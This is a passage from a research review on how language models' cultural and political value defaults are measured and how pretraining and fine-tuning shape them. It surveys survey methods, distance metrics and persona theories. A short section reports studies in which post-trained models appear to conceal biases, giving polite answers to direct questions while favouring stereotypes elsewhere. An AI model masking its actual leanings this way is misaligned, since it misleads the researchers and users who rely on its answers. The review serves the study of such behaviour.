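A short program can also succeed by storing the survey answers, even if the model knows nothing about the country. Suppose a survey has 100 questions with four options each. Three whole-number percentages, at 7 bits each, are enough to record a country's answers to one question, so a table of all the answers takes about 2,100 bits, plus some code to look them up. A score meant to test whether the model already knew the answers therefore has to include questions that the program's author hasn't seen.

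Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, doubt that models have enough cultural knowledge to begin with. They used a language model to tag public datasets, and found cultural content in 65 per cent of sampled pretraining documents, 12 per cent of prompts in a fine-tuning set and under 1 per cent of prompts in a reasoning set. The pretraining documents covered some countries far more heavily than others. When Sahu and colleagues further fine-tuned a small multilingual assistant on about 475,000 examples tagged as cultural, its accuracy on NormAd, a test of etiquette in different countries, rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

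That is a poor result for so much data, but the examples came from a general-purpose dataset, were mostly translated, and weren't written to teach a country's norms. In another experiment, Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on the full dataset with labels for culture, place, language and other properties. It scored 8 points higher on NormAd than a copy trained on the same data without labels. The labels added little cultural knowledge, so at least part of the problem was probably that the model had trouble using what it had learned.

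Even if a model has learned how people in a country answer questions about values, a program that names the country shows only that the model can be steered toward those answers. When the country isn't named, the model may still give answers typical of another country.

### Five ways to tell the readings apart

Researchers can't tell from a model's default values alone whether fine-tuning selected existing values or rewrote them. They also have to look at how the defaults changed and what other values the model can still express. The table lists the result expected from each test if one reading is entirely right.

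| Test | Only tone changes | Training selects a persona | Training rewrites values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a small dose of local examples | Default stays | Default moves | Default moves slowly, with more data |
| Compare training with a prompt that names the country | Only the prompt moves the answers | Both give similar answers | Training can give answers that the prompt couldn't |
| Ask about subjects absent from the training | No movement | Answers move towards the new persona's | Movement mainly on trained subjects |
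| Prompt for the old persona | Old answers, as before | Old answers come back | Old answers don't come back |
| Train briefly on other data | No change to reverse | Old default returns quickly | Old default returns slowly, if at all |

If the default moves after a little fine-tuning, the model may have selected a persona, memorised the survey answers, or picked up a habit, such as choosing the middle of every scale, that shifts its average without changing its opinions. A default that doesn't move is also ambiguous. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that AceGPT-7B, a model post-trained on Arabic text, did not move towards Arab values. This is weak evidence for the tone-only reading, because the paper attributes the Western bias it found largely to the survey method, which used ten questions in English, and AceGPT's answers didn't yield a usable position on the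 cultural map.

To compare prompting with training, researchers tell the original model to answer as a person from the country, then put the same questions to the fine-tuned version without that instruction. A close match between the answers favours selection, because a prompt that only names the country has to draw on what the original model already contains. But the answers could also match because both methods produce the same stereotype, or because rewriting happens to lead to the same answers.

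The comparison also has to use the same underlying model throughout. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from LIMA's) studied 57 persona attributes in seven pairs of open models. It could predict how persona prompts would change answers to new questions in some models, but patterns learned from one model generally didn't improve predictions for another. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (2025) uses a method between prompting and fine-tuning, which trains a prompt made of numbers while the model's weights stay frozen. If this works, the weights don't need to change, but the model may not have known the answers beforehand, because the trained prompt can carry new information.

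Questions on subjects that the fine-tuning didn't cover provide better evidence. Suppose, in another invented example, that A agrees with probability 0.3 that children should always obey their parents, and B with probability 0.7. With the original weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the default probability of agreement is 0.34. Changing the weights to 0.2 and 0.8 raises it to 0.62, even if the training examples were all about divorce. Rewriting only A's view of divorce would leave it at 0.34. In practice, rewriting one opinion could also change related ones if the model uses some of the same internal features for both.

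*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that when training can change every layer, the rate at which a persona appears on trained subjects often predicts its rate on other subjects, as one would expect from selection. But an "unsafe" persona spread more strongly when researchers trained only early layers than when they trained only later ones, so if a model changes little on untrained subjects, the reason could be which layers were trained. Fine-tuning can also shift a model's cultural profile in different directions depending on the language of the questions, as *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024) found with the model mT5-small. This is hard to explain by the choice of one new character.

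In the toy model, prompting for the old persona separated the two cases. If the old answers come back, that favours selection over rewriting, though a rewritten model might still be able to reproduce what Americans tend to say when asked. If they don't, the model may have become worse at adopting any persona. Kang and colleagues argue that instruction tuning has this effect because it trains a model to keep one voice whatever the context.

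Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest regional training might add to this rigidity. Telling global models to answer as an average Indian moved them about 20 per cent closer to India on the values map, but moved the Indian models only about 6 per cent closer. Asking for several unrelated personas as well would be a useful control. If the model can still play those convincingly but not the old one, rewriting becomes more likely.

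The test of fast return comes from work on much simpler models. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) taught small models skills such as counting a particular symbol in a string, then fine-tuned them to count a different one. In some training data the two counts always differed by the same amount, so a model could keep its old method and add a constant. Jain and colleagues call a small change that leaves the old skill intact a "wrapper". They often found wrappers, and could restore the old skill by removing a few weights or training for a few steps on the original kind of data.

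The toy model would be more complicated if fine-tuning put a wrapper around a value. The network could still compute persona A's answer as 0.8, with a late adjustment turning it into 0.41. Prompting for A would then suggest that the value had been rewritten, while a fast return to the old answer under further training would show that it had survived. But the further training might itself teach foreign values, especially if a foreign model wrote the examples. Researchers could check this by giving the same training to a similar model that never had the old default and comparing how quickly each model's answers change.

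Researchers cannot observe personas directly in any of these tests, so they infer them from a model's answers or from patterns in its activations. The division into A and B is a choice. Someone could describe the altered A as a third persona that had a tiny weight all along, and no set of answers to a single question would prove them wrong. Selection and rewriting can also happen together. If training makes the weights equal and lowers A's probability of agreeing to 0.5, the default is again 0.40, and prompting for A gives 0.50. A real national model could well combine the two in different proportions for divorce, religion and military rule.

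## How is a model's value default measured?

Researchers usually measure a model's value default by giving it questions that social scientists wrote for people and comparing its answers with the human ones. The human answers mostly come from the World Values Survey (WVS), which began in 1981. Its seventh wave covers 93,728 people in 64 countries, nearly all interviewed between 2017 and 2022, as Czolgowski and Iyasele report in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). An eighth wave began in January 2024 and should run until 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page, so most studies still compare models with opinions that people gave before ChatGPT existed. Poland took no part in the seventh wave, so Czolgowski and Iyasele had to judge a Polish model against Slovak answers. Merging the WVS with a sister survey raises the coverage to 92 countries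 and regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*.

Many studies reduce these answers to a position on the two-axis Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular-rational values measures how important religious doctrine is in a society. The axis from survival to self-expression values measures how free people are from family obligations when they plan their lives. The same text describes movement towards the secular, self-expressive corner as "emancipatory moral progression", so a government that wants a more traditional model may not regard the map as neutral.

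A country's position on the cultural map comes from ten survey items, including trust in other people, national pride, the importance of God, and whether abortion is ever justifiable. Researchers standardise each country's average answers and use principal component analysis to find the two weighted sums of the items that best separate the countries. These sums form the map's axes. According to a page hosted by KTH, a Swedish university, the two axes explain more than 70 per cent of the variation between countries. Researchers put a model's answers through the same calculation to place it on the same map. Because each point is an average, it doesn't show whether a population agrees or is evenly divided.

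### Three ways to get an answer

The cheapest method is to read token probabilities. The prompt contains a question with options labelled A to D and stops where the answer should begin. The researcher takes the probability of each letter as the next token and divides it by the total for all four:

p(A) = P("A") / [P("A") + P("B") + P("C") + P("D")]

A single pass through the model gives a full probability distribution, but only for the first token. A model that gives "A" a higher probability than the other letters might still be far more likely to begin with "As an AI".

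The second method is repeated sampling, in which the researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it answers, and counts the answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele asked 100 times for each type of respondent. The researcher sets the amount of randomness, so the spread of the answers partly depends on that setting.

The method of choosing a model's answers can greatly change the result. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 WVS questions to four models and calculated the mean squared difference between their answers and each country's average answers. When a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model explained its reasoning and he sampled its answers, the difference from the United States was 0.022, about as large as the difference between two Western countries. When he instead took the most probable token at every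 step, it was 0.188. The largest difference he reports between two human populations, Germany and Iran, is 0.069.

Finally, researchers can let the model write freely, as it would for a user, and have a person or another model classify the reply as for, against or neutral. *Value Drifts*, a study of post-training, uses this method. Of the three methods, it produces text closest to what citizens will see, but the classifier makes mistakes, and researchers seldom have a human survey in the same form to compare the results with.

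### Distance and spread

Suppose a question has four ordered options, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 4 for "strongly agree". The invented figures below give the shares of human and model answers for each option, with running totals.

| Option | Humans | Model | Humans, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
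| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move. For ordered options, it equals the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals, here 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8. The largest possible distance on a four-point scale is 3, so the normalised distance is 0.8 / 3, or about 0.27. Researchers often prefer the Wasserstein distance to measures such as Kullback-Leibler divergence, which ignore the order of the options and so count a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" the same as a shift to "strongly disagree".

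The dispersion ratio is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers. Both are 0.94 here, so the ratio is 1. The model's answers vary as much as the human answers but are centered on a different point of the scale, which the ratio alone doesn't show.

Distance alone can mislead too. A model that chose option 3 every time would have a Wasserstein distance of 0.7 from the same humans, slightly lower than the model in the table, but a dispersion ratio of zero. Czolgowski and Iyasele found a similar pattern when they asked the Polish model Bielik to answer as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. On a scale from 1 to 10 for the importance of God, 37 per cent of such men chose 10. Bielik chose 5 in 90 per cent of its answers, giving a normalised distance of 0.365 from the men's answers.

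Models' answers often vary too little. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) had models answer on behalf of individual survey participants and reports median dispersion ratios of 0.49, 0.58 and 0.63 in three datasets. The ratio in a fourth was 0.99, but it was based on only four questions. Answers can also be too similar across countries. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the models' profiles for all countries lay close together near the middle of nearly every scale, so a country with middling views would look well represented by accident.

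A model can match a population well on both measures and still combine opinions in an odd way. For example, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may also tend to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický therefore compared how answers to different questions correlate. On this measure, the Mistral setup with the excellent score of 0.022 differed from Americans by 1.62, whereas human populations differ from one another by 0.64 to 0.95.

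### Whose answer is it?

Bielik's answer about God was an attempt to imitate an American, so it doesn't show what Bielik would tell a Polish user who asked directly. Studies of "cultural alignment" often confuse the value default with the accuracy of a simulated national respondent. That accuracy depends on how much the model has learned about a population and how well it can imitate it. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) criticizes most earlier work for this confusion, since it put a nationality in the prompt.

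Models also state a group's distribution of answers more accurately than they reproduce it by imitating individuals. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models' single answers with the distributions they stated for a whole group. On American survey questions, the stated distributions were 0.011 to 0.023 from the human ones on a measure where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 for single answers. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that simulated individuals varied far too little, with a standard deviation 0.42 below the human figure on average, while stated distributions were 0.04 above it.

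A model must also be able to produce a valid answer, which is a skill separate from its values. Base models are bad at this because they haven't been trained to follow instructions. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave people and eleven models the same hypothetical situations in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* Between 0.2 and 0.8 per cent of the human responses were invalid. The base models gave invalid responses at a much higher rate than the instruction-tuned ones, often because they ignored the requested format or listed several options. Discarding these responses leaves less data, and the remaining answers may not be typical.

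Token probabilities always produce a distribution, which can hide the fact that the model was unlikely to answer with any of the letters. If the four letters together have a probability of 2 per cent, the formula scales them up to 100 per cent and discards the rest of what the model was likely to write. The result may mostly reflect a bias towards certain letters. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found biases towards particular letters and positions on most survey questions in every model it tested, and the letter bias remained common in the larger ones. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), reversing the order of the answers shifted Llama 2 13B's choices about four times as much as typing errors did. Both papers tested models that are now old, but much of the early research on values used base models of that generation.

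A habit of this kind can be mistaken for a value. Suppose a base model's answers match the human distribution in the table, except that half the time it picks the first option whatever the question. Its answers will be distributed (0.55, 0.10, 0.20, 0.15), with an average of 1.95 instead of 2.9. If post-training removes only this habit, the average rises by almost a whole point, and a researcher could easily report that post-training had changed the model's values. Asking again with the options reversed and averaging the two results gives 2.7, but it also puts more answers at both ends of the scale and raises the dispersion ratio to about 1.35.

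### How far the results can move

Finished assistants give valid answers much more often, but their answers aren't necessarily stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five assistants, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on 180 questions with human answers from 15 countries. They changed only the order of the options and whether the model replied with a number or the full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, average answers often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries, so the format of a question could matter more than the typical difference between two countries.

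Khan and colleagues also looked for values in models' decisions by having the models judge pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, for example individualist or collectivist. They varied whether the models compared the letters or rated each separately, whether the scale had four, five or six points, whether the models gave reasons first, and whether they played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Asking for reasons had an effect of 0.77 on ratings for long-term against short-term orientation, but only 0.015 for attitudes to power. Differences between roles might be reasonable, since applicants and managers could judge the same letter differently. The effect of adding a sixth point to the scale is harder to explain that way, although it was small (below 0.09 on every dimension).

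Two further tests by Khan and colleagues are less damaging than they first appear. In the first, grouping countries by a few cultural dimensions matched the grouping by all six little better than chance, but this was also true of the human data. In the second, models told to answer as people from particular countries gave answers 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries were from each other, or 1.94 times with an optimised prompt. Part of that gap may come from comparing a model's single answer, which must be a whole point on the scale, with figures for a population.

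*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* applies a similar check to the cultural map. For each model and question, it adds the variation from random sampling to the variation from rewording the prompt, then divides the sum by the variation between models. This ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one Mistral model by up to 2.4 units, which is as far apart as some countries are, but moved a small Qwen model by only 0.11. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, so it had no position on the map.

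The ratio test is hard to pass, because models that all held the same values would differ very little and would fail it even if each answered quite consistently. The broad result held up, since every model with a position landed in the self-expressive half of the map. But all the prompts told the model that it was a human being, and many added "average" or "typical", so even these positions are not pure defaults.

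### Better questions

Khan and colleagues say their results don't make such surveys fundamentally invalid. One reply to them is that surveys should measure the distribution of a model's answers rather than a single answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, putting 150,000 queries to each of 106 models across 625 scenarios. They argue that individual answers vary around a stable centre, and they attribute about 92 per cent of the gap between models and human populations to a difference in averages. Some of their evidence for this stability comes from predicting emojis, a task only distantly related to values. Averaging also removes only random variation, so if a model consistently prefers agreeable answers, that preference will remain in the average however many queries are used.

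Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, replaced direct WVS questions with two-option dilemmas. They did so because, when they asked three small assistants the direct questions with a nationality in the prompt, one refused up to 30 per cent of them and another gave 40 per cent of its answers as 5 or 6 out of 10. For example, a question about the importance of religion became a choice between supporting and opposing a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They randomised which option was A and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two letters. They also gave direct questions and matching dilemmas to 65 Vietnamese people, and the answers were significantly related for six of the ten values. This is an unusually good check, but the dilemmas for the other four values may measure something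 else.

Forcing a choice can also make the results hard to interpret. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries without a neutral option, it ranked some nationalities above others. When they offered a neutral option, it chose that option every time. The experiment can't show whether the forced choice created a preference that the model doesn't otherwise have, or the neutral option let it conceal one by giving a safe answer.

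A study by Weeber and colleagues suggests that post-training may conceal a model's biases even in invented situations, which social scientists use partly because people answer them less guardedly than direct questions. The German participants, asked to imagine being landlords, rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who were not trans, on a five-point scale for an invitation to view a flat. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter assistant rated them 0.15 points higher. On a separate test with ambiguous questions, the same assistant favoured stereotyped answers about gender identity. Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger polite behaviour learned in post-training, though they did not train any models to test this. A dilemma that names a religion or a nationality could have the same effect.

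Libovický recommends letting the model reason before it answers, drawing dozens of samples and using several measures. The most informative comparison for a nationally fine-tuned model is with the model it was tuned from, using identical questions and settings, because any bias the two share will largely cancel out. Differences in their ability to give valid answers won't cancel out, because local fine-tuning can change that ability along with the values. Each score must therefore be reported with the model's rate of invalid answers and refusals.

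## What values does a base model have before post-training?

A base model learns to predict text, so it reproduces opinions roughly in proportion to how often they appear in its training text. If most of that text about unmarried couples treats living together as normal, the model will give more probability to continuations that do the same. These probabilities before post-training are the model's value prior. Developers influence them indirectly by choosing the training text.

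### How a text collection favours some values

Each language's share of the data is the easiest influence to measure. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) compares each language's share of the world's websites with its number of native speakers. English has 49.7 per cent of websites, although under 5 per cent of people grow up speaking it. Hindi has about 350 million native speakers and 0.04 per cent of websites, and Hausa, a West African language, has 54 million speakers and 0.0001 per cent. By the same measure, German has roughly 30,000 times as many websites per native speaker as Hausa. Training data can be even more skewed towards English. Chae and colleagues put the English share above 90 per cent for GPT-3 and Llama 3.

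A base model's values also depend on who wrote its training data. Johnson, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, describe the dominant voice in GPT-3's training data as English-speaking, based in the United States, and typical of people with the access and inclination to write online. They sometimes saw the effect of this voice when GPT-3 changed the values embedded in a text.

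Other languages have the same problem on a smaller scale. Kazemi and colleagues point out that the people who write most of a country's online text may differ from everyone else in age, class and gender, and that censorship keeps some opinions off the web. In their study, models were especially bad at reproducing the values of Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan, and Freedom House rates the last three "not free". Training on more Tajik web text might bring a model closer to what Tajiks can safely publish than to what they believe. The surveys that researchers use for comparison could have a similar flaw, because people in an authoritarian state may also be careful with an interviewer.

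The third influence is the question itself. Kang and colleagues' mixture of speakers is a helpful way to see why. A bare question contains little evidence about who is speaking, so the weight of each kind of speaker z depends on how much of the text z wrote and how likely z is to write that question q:

weight of z given q ∝ (share of text written by z) × P(q | z)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Americans wrote 40 per cent of the training text and Indonesians 1 per cent, but that Indonesians raise the question of unmarried couples ten times as often per page. When that question comes up, the odds that the writer is American rather than Indonesian fall from 40:1 to 4:1, so the American view still dominates. But if the user asks in Indonesian, the writer is much less likely to be American, and the model may give an Indonesian answer without being told to. A base model can therefore have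 different default values in each language. Format can have a similar effect, because a question with lettered options looks like an exam or a survey, while the same question after "Dear Abby" looks like a letter to an American advice column.

### Many speakers or one opinion

If a base model agrees with a statement half the time, it might be reproducing people with firm and opposite views, or it might have one lukewarm opinion. Researchers can distinguish these by asking two related questions in the same text, but not by repeating one question in fresh prompts, because the model starts over each time.

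Suppose personas A and B from the earlier toy model have equal weights. A agrees with probability 0.8 that divorce is a private matter and with probability 0.3 that children should always obey their parents. For B, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. If the question about obedience comes first, the model agrees with probability 0.50. If the model has just written that divorce is not a private matter, the speaker is more likely to be B, and the probability rises to 0.61. If it has just written that divorce is private, the probability falls to 0.41. A model with a separate, moderate opinion on each subject would stay at 0.50 in both cases.

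If a base model can answer as a wide range of speakers, a team fine-tuning it for local use may only need to make some of them more likely. If the model already answers as one speaker in nearly every context, the team has to displace that speaker.

There is some evidence that models contain such a spread of values. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares how similarly models represent 43 countries internally with how similar those countries are in the World Values Survey. Across 903 pairs of countries, the correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.52 at the layers the study reports, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance alone. The models have evidently learned something about which countries share values beyond what distance predicts. But this doesn't show which values a model expresses by default.

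A base model may also blur the differences between cultures' values. According to Kazemi and colleagues' review, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2023) found that pretrained models capture these differences, but too weakly to match established surveys.

### Comparisons of base models and assistants

Early comparisons were mostly about American politics. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models with US opinion surveys, and Kazemi and colleagues cite that study as evidence that some models tuned on human feedback lean left. David Rozado gave political orientation tests to a range of models. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that most of the finished assistants he tested, including GPT-4 and models from the Llama family, leaned left, while their base models were comparatively neutral. They infer that post-training plays a decisive part in the worldview a model expresses.

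A left-right test measures little of a model's values on religion, family or authority, where countries differ most. A base model could be neutral between American parties and still reflect thoroughly American assumptions.

Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024), in *DailyDilemmas*, studied something closer to cultural values. They used GPT-4 to write 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and to list the values behind each action. One dilemma is whether to eat a dish you dislike to avoid hurting the friend who cooked it. They then grouped the values under theories that included the two axes of the World Values Survey's cultural map, and calculated how much more often a model selected each group of values than neglected it.

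Llama 3 70B and its instruction-tuned version had similar preferences on three of the four ends of those axes. On the fourth, traditional values, the base model scored 3.64 per cent and the instruction-tuned version 0.08 per cent. Chiu and colleagues call this a small difference and conclude that post-training seems not to have changed the model's cultural preferences, which resembled those of English-speaking countries in both versions. They suggest that Western sources are probably over-represented in both stages of training. The two versions differed in emotional tone, with the instruction-tuned version favouring values such as joy and optimism more.

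The difference on traditional values may not be so small. In the same study, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral differed from the other assistants by about 6 points on secular-rational values, the opposite end of the same axis, and Chiu and colleagues treat that as a notable inconsistency. The gap between the two versions of Llama 3 is more than half that size, and it is on the axis that a religious or conservative government would probably care about most.

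The prompt they used for the base models is a more serious problem. They made at least 20 attempts for each base model before settling on a prompt that described a chatbot for users with dilemmas and gave worked examples in chat format. In one example the chatbot decides that a park ranger should confront some campers, and in another that a scientist should abandon a risky drug. The study therefore compares an assistant with a base model that has been shown how to write like one. If a base model can write as many different speakers, this prompt would favour the one most like the finished assistant, and similar values would be unsurprising.

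Even with this help, two other base models failed. Llama 2 70B chose the first action in all 30 dilemmas it was given, and Mixtral repeated the question. Chiu and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 succeeded because its pretraining data was much larger or included text similar to the task. The second explanation would make the distinction between a base model and an assistant less clear, because pretraining data that contains chatbot conversations can also pass on the opinions in them.

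### A Chinese base model under pressure

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study by a different team from the one behind *Do LLMs Have Values?*. It tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on identical prompts. Each prompt set two of the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory against each other. In one, a country plans a dam that would give it power over its region but harm the countries downstream. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios out in full and scored the responses.

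Both versions moved towards one of the two values when the prompt asked for advice from someone committed to it, and away from it when the prompt named someone committed to the other. So the model could adopt different outlooks before instruction tuning.

The prompts that invited criticism of a value are more informative about the base model's prior values. On a scale from −2 (rejects the value) to +2 (defends it), the base model averaged −0.67 for power and +0.15 for universalism, which means concern for all people and for nature. The instruction-tuned version averaged −1.35 and +0.58, so instruction tuning widened an existing difference. These results are inconsistent with the views that a base model is neutral and that post-training leaves its values unchanged.

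The largest differences appeared when the prompt called for an immediate choice in an emergency. The table shows how far five of the values rose or fell in priority relative to the ordinary version of each dilemma.

| Value | Change in the base model | Change in the instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Power | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Stimulation | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Hedonism | +0.30 | −0.96 |
| Conformity | −1.34 | +0.40 |
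| Universalism | −1.87 | +0.07 |

The base model may have no fixed attitude to power, and the prompt may largely determine whether it appears to seek power. The emergency prompt opens with an urgent update from a commander. In the scenario, the reader alone has the power to act and must defend their choice as a necessary evil. In ordinary text, such an opening probably leads to the words of a ruthless character in a thriller, so a model that predicts text well should write like one. The instruction-tuned version is more likely to keep its assistant's voice whatever the prompt looks like.

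Zhang and colleagues call the comparison exploratory because it covers only one pair of models. Every score also depends on how GPT-4o interprets the responses, and a base model's text may be harder to score if it strays from the question.

### What a neutral score can hide

"Comparatively neutral" could describe several very different models. Suppose a model answers the same question many times on a scale from 1 to 10. The three patterns of answers below all have the same average.

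| Pattern of answers | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the ten points at random | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| 5 or 6, equally often | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 or 10, equally often | 5.5 | 4.5 |

All three models would appear neutral in a report that gives only their average answers. The first may not be responding to the question at all, the second has a steady, moderate position, and the third reproduces the views of two opposed camps.

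Averaging the answers to many questions hides the difference even more. A political test might have 60 statements, half left-wing and half right-wing, and score each answer as −1 or +1. The average score of a model that chooses at random would have a standard deviation of 1/√60, or about 0.13, so it would fall within 0.26 of the centre about 95 per cent of the time. A model that agrees with everything would score exactly in the centre. Llama 2's tendency to always choose the first action would also look like perfect moderation on a test where the first option was left-wing in half the questions and right-wing in the other half.

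Researchers have to look at each question separately to tell noise from a real spread of opinion. If a model reproduces a population in which 80 per cent favour one policy and 30 per cent favour another, its individual answers will vary a lot, but a second round of sampling will again give roughly 80 and 30 per cent. A model that answers at random will give about 50 per cent for each policy.

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, measured this kind of stability in six finished assistants from Google and OpenAI. They asked each one to imagine surveying a group of people on a topic, calculated the share in favour, and correlated the results across repeated rounds. A score of 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means randomness. Samples of real survey respondents scored between 0.66 and 0.84, and the models scored lower in all four languages tested. A model's consistency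 predicted its match with human values better than its language skills did.

Base models would probably do worse, given how often they fail to produce a valid answer. If so, some of the apparent shift from a neutral base model to an opinionated assistant comes from the assistant being better able to answer the question. Noise pulls every score towards the middle, so removing it would reveal a lean that the base model already had. Rozado's result fits both this explanation and one in which post-training creates the lean. The Qwen2.5 results give some reason to take the first explanation seriously, because the base version treated power and universalism differently even when the prompt invited criticism of both.

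### Does more online text give a better match?

If the text collection shapes a model's values, models should be better at reproducing the values of people who write a lot online. Kazemi and colleagues tested this with 94 questions from the World Values Survey and 21 country-language pairs, such as Kenya and Swahili. They asked GPT-4o each question in the local language, told it to respond as a citizen of the country, and averaged three answers. They counted an error when the model's average differed from the human average by at least half of the human average. For example, if people averaged 4 out of 10, a model average of 6 was an error.

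The error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the fewest websites as for those with the most. The logarithm of the number of websites accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in error rates for GPT-4o and 72 per cent for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

The error measure depends on which way the scale runs. If people average 9 out of 10 and the model answers 5, the difference is 44 per cent of the human average and doesn't count as an error. If the scale is reversed, 9 becomes 2 and 5 becomes 6, so the same difference is 200 per cent of the human average and does count. Kazemi and colleagues also tried other thresholds. The link with websites was strongest at around 60 per cent and weaker at 10 per cent, where the model made many errors in nearly every language.

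A correlation across 21 pairs also can't establish that the missing text causes the errors. Countries whose languages have few websites tend to be poorer, and many hold values further from those of the United States. A model that ignored the instruction and always answered as an American would make more errors about Ethiopia than about Germany, even if it had been trained on a lot of Amharic text. The correlation weakened when Kazemi and colleagues left out English, Spanish and Portuguese, which people use in many countries. They excluded Mandarin from the main results after finding an unusually high error rate, so the study can't establish how well the pattern holds for China.

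The gap between languages with many and few websites narrowed by about 10 percentage points from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, which suggests that text volume isn't the whole explanation. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the narrowing to new data and methods, but part of it came from GPT-4o doing worse on well-represented languages, especially American English.

Above all, these were finished assistants that had been told which country to represent, so the study measures imitation and leaves their defaults unknown.

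Rystrøm and colleagues tried to measure models' default values by using language as the only clue to nationality. They reasoned that questions in Danish or Dutch should produce Danish or Dutch values if pretraining text sets a model's values, but answers closer to American values if mostly English post-training sets them. Five of the six models were closer to American values when asked in Dutch, three when asked in Danish, and none when asked in Portuguese. The result doesn't clearly favour either explanation. Even a strong American lean in Dutch would not rule out pretraining as the cause, because a model pretrained mostly on English text could express opinions from that text in Dutch. Testing the base versions of the same models would separate the two explanations better.

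### Do base models from different countries start from different defaults?

None of these studies asked American, Chinese and European base models the same value questions. The Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 results come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly, and Mixtral, the only European base model among them, gave no usable answers. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which argues that post-training and survey fine-tuning erase cross-cultural variance, includes a Llama 3.1 base model, but it is also American.

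Base models from different countries may differ in their values. A Chinese developer, for example, can include more Chinese text, whose publishers work under different laws and social pressures. But the large developers also draw on much of the same English-language web, and recent web text contains more and more chatbot writing. Both would tend to make base models more alike.

The post-trained assistants look quite similar. In Zhang and colleagues' ordinary dilemmas, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had the same four values at the top (security, universalism, benevolence and self-direction) and the same two at the bottom (power and hedonism). Their rankings of all ten values correlate at about 0.87. Some of this agreement could come from the scenarios, which put the same pairs of values in conflict for every model, or from the use of a single judge. The models could also have differed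 more before similar post-training brought them closer.

This leaves a practical gap for a programme such as AI Singapore's, which has built on both American and Chinese models. Open base models have public weights, so a team could ask each candidate the same questions in Indonesian, Thai and English before choosing one. The test would need several prompt formats that don't introduce a chatbot, and enough repeated answers to distinguish a real lean in values from noise.

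## At which stage of training is the value default set?

In the few studies that have followed a model through post-training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did the most to set its default values. Preference optimisation changed them much less, although it can reverse a default if the preferred and rejected answers express conflicting values. Pretraining's contribution is harder to determine because base models are difficult to question.

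### Tracking opinions during fine-tuning

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of their models at regular intervals during post-training and asked each copy the same questions. The four base models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They took the questions from PRISM, a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries, choosing 550 on which values differ. There are 50 questions for each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion, religion, the death penalty and family. One question is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

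Each copy wrote five free-form answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral (which included avoiding the question). Averaging these probabilities gives a share for each stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 per cent.

They describe the changes with two numbers:

drift magnitude = share of a stance at the end of a training stage − its share at the start

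drift time = steps until the share is near its highest or lowest point ÷ all steps in the stage

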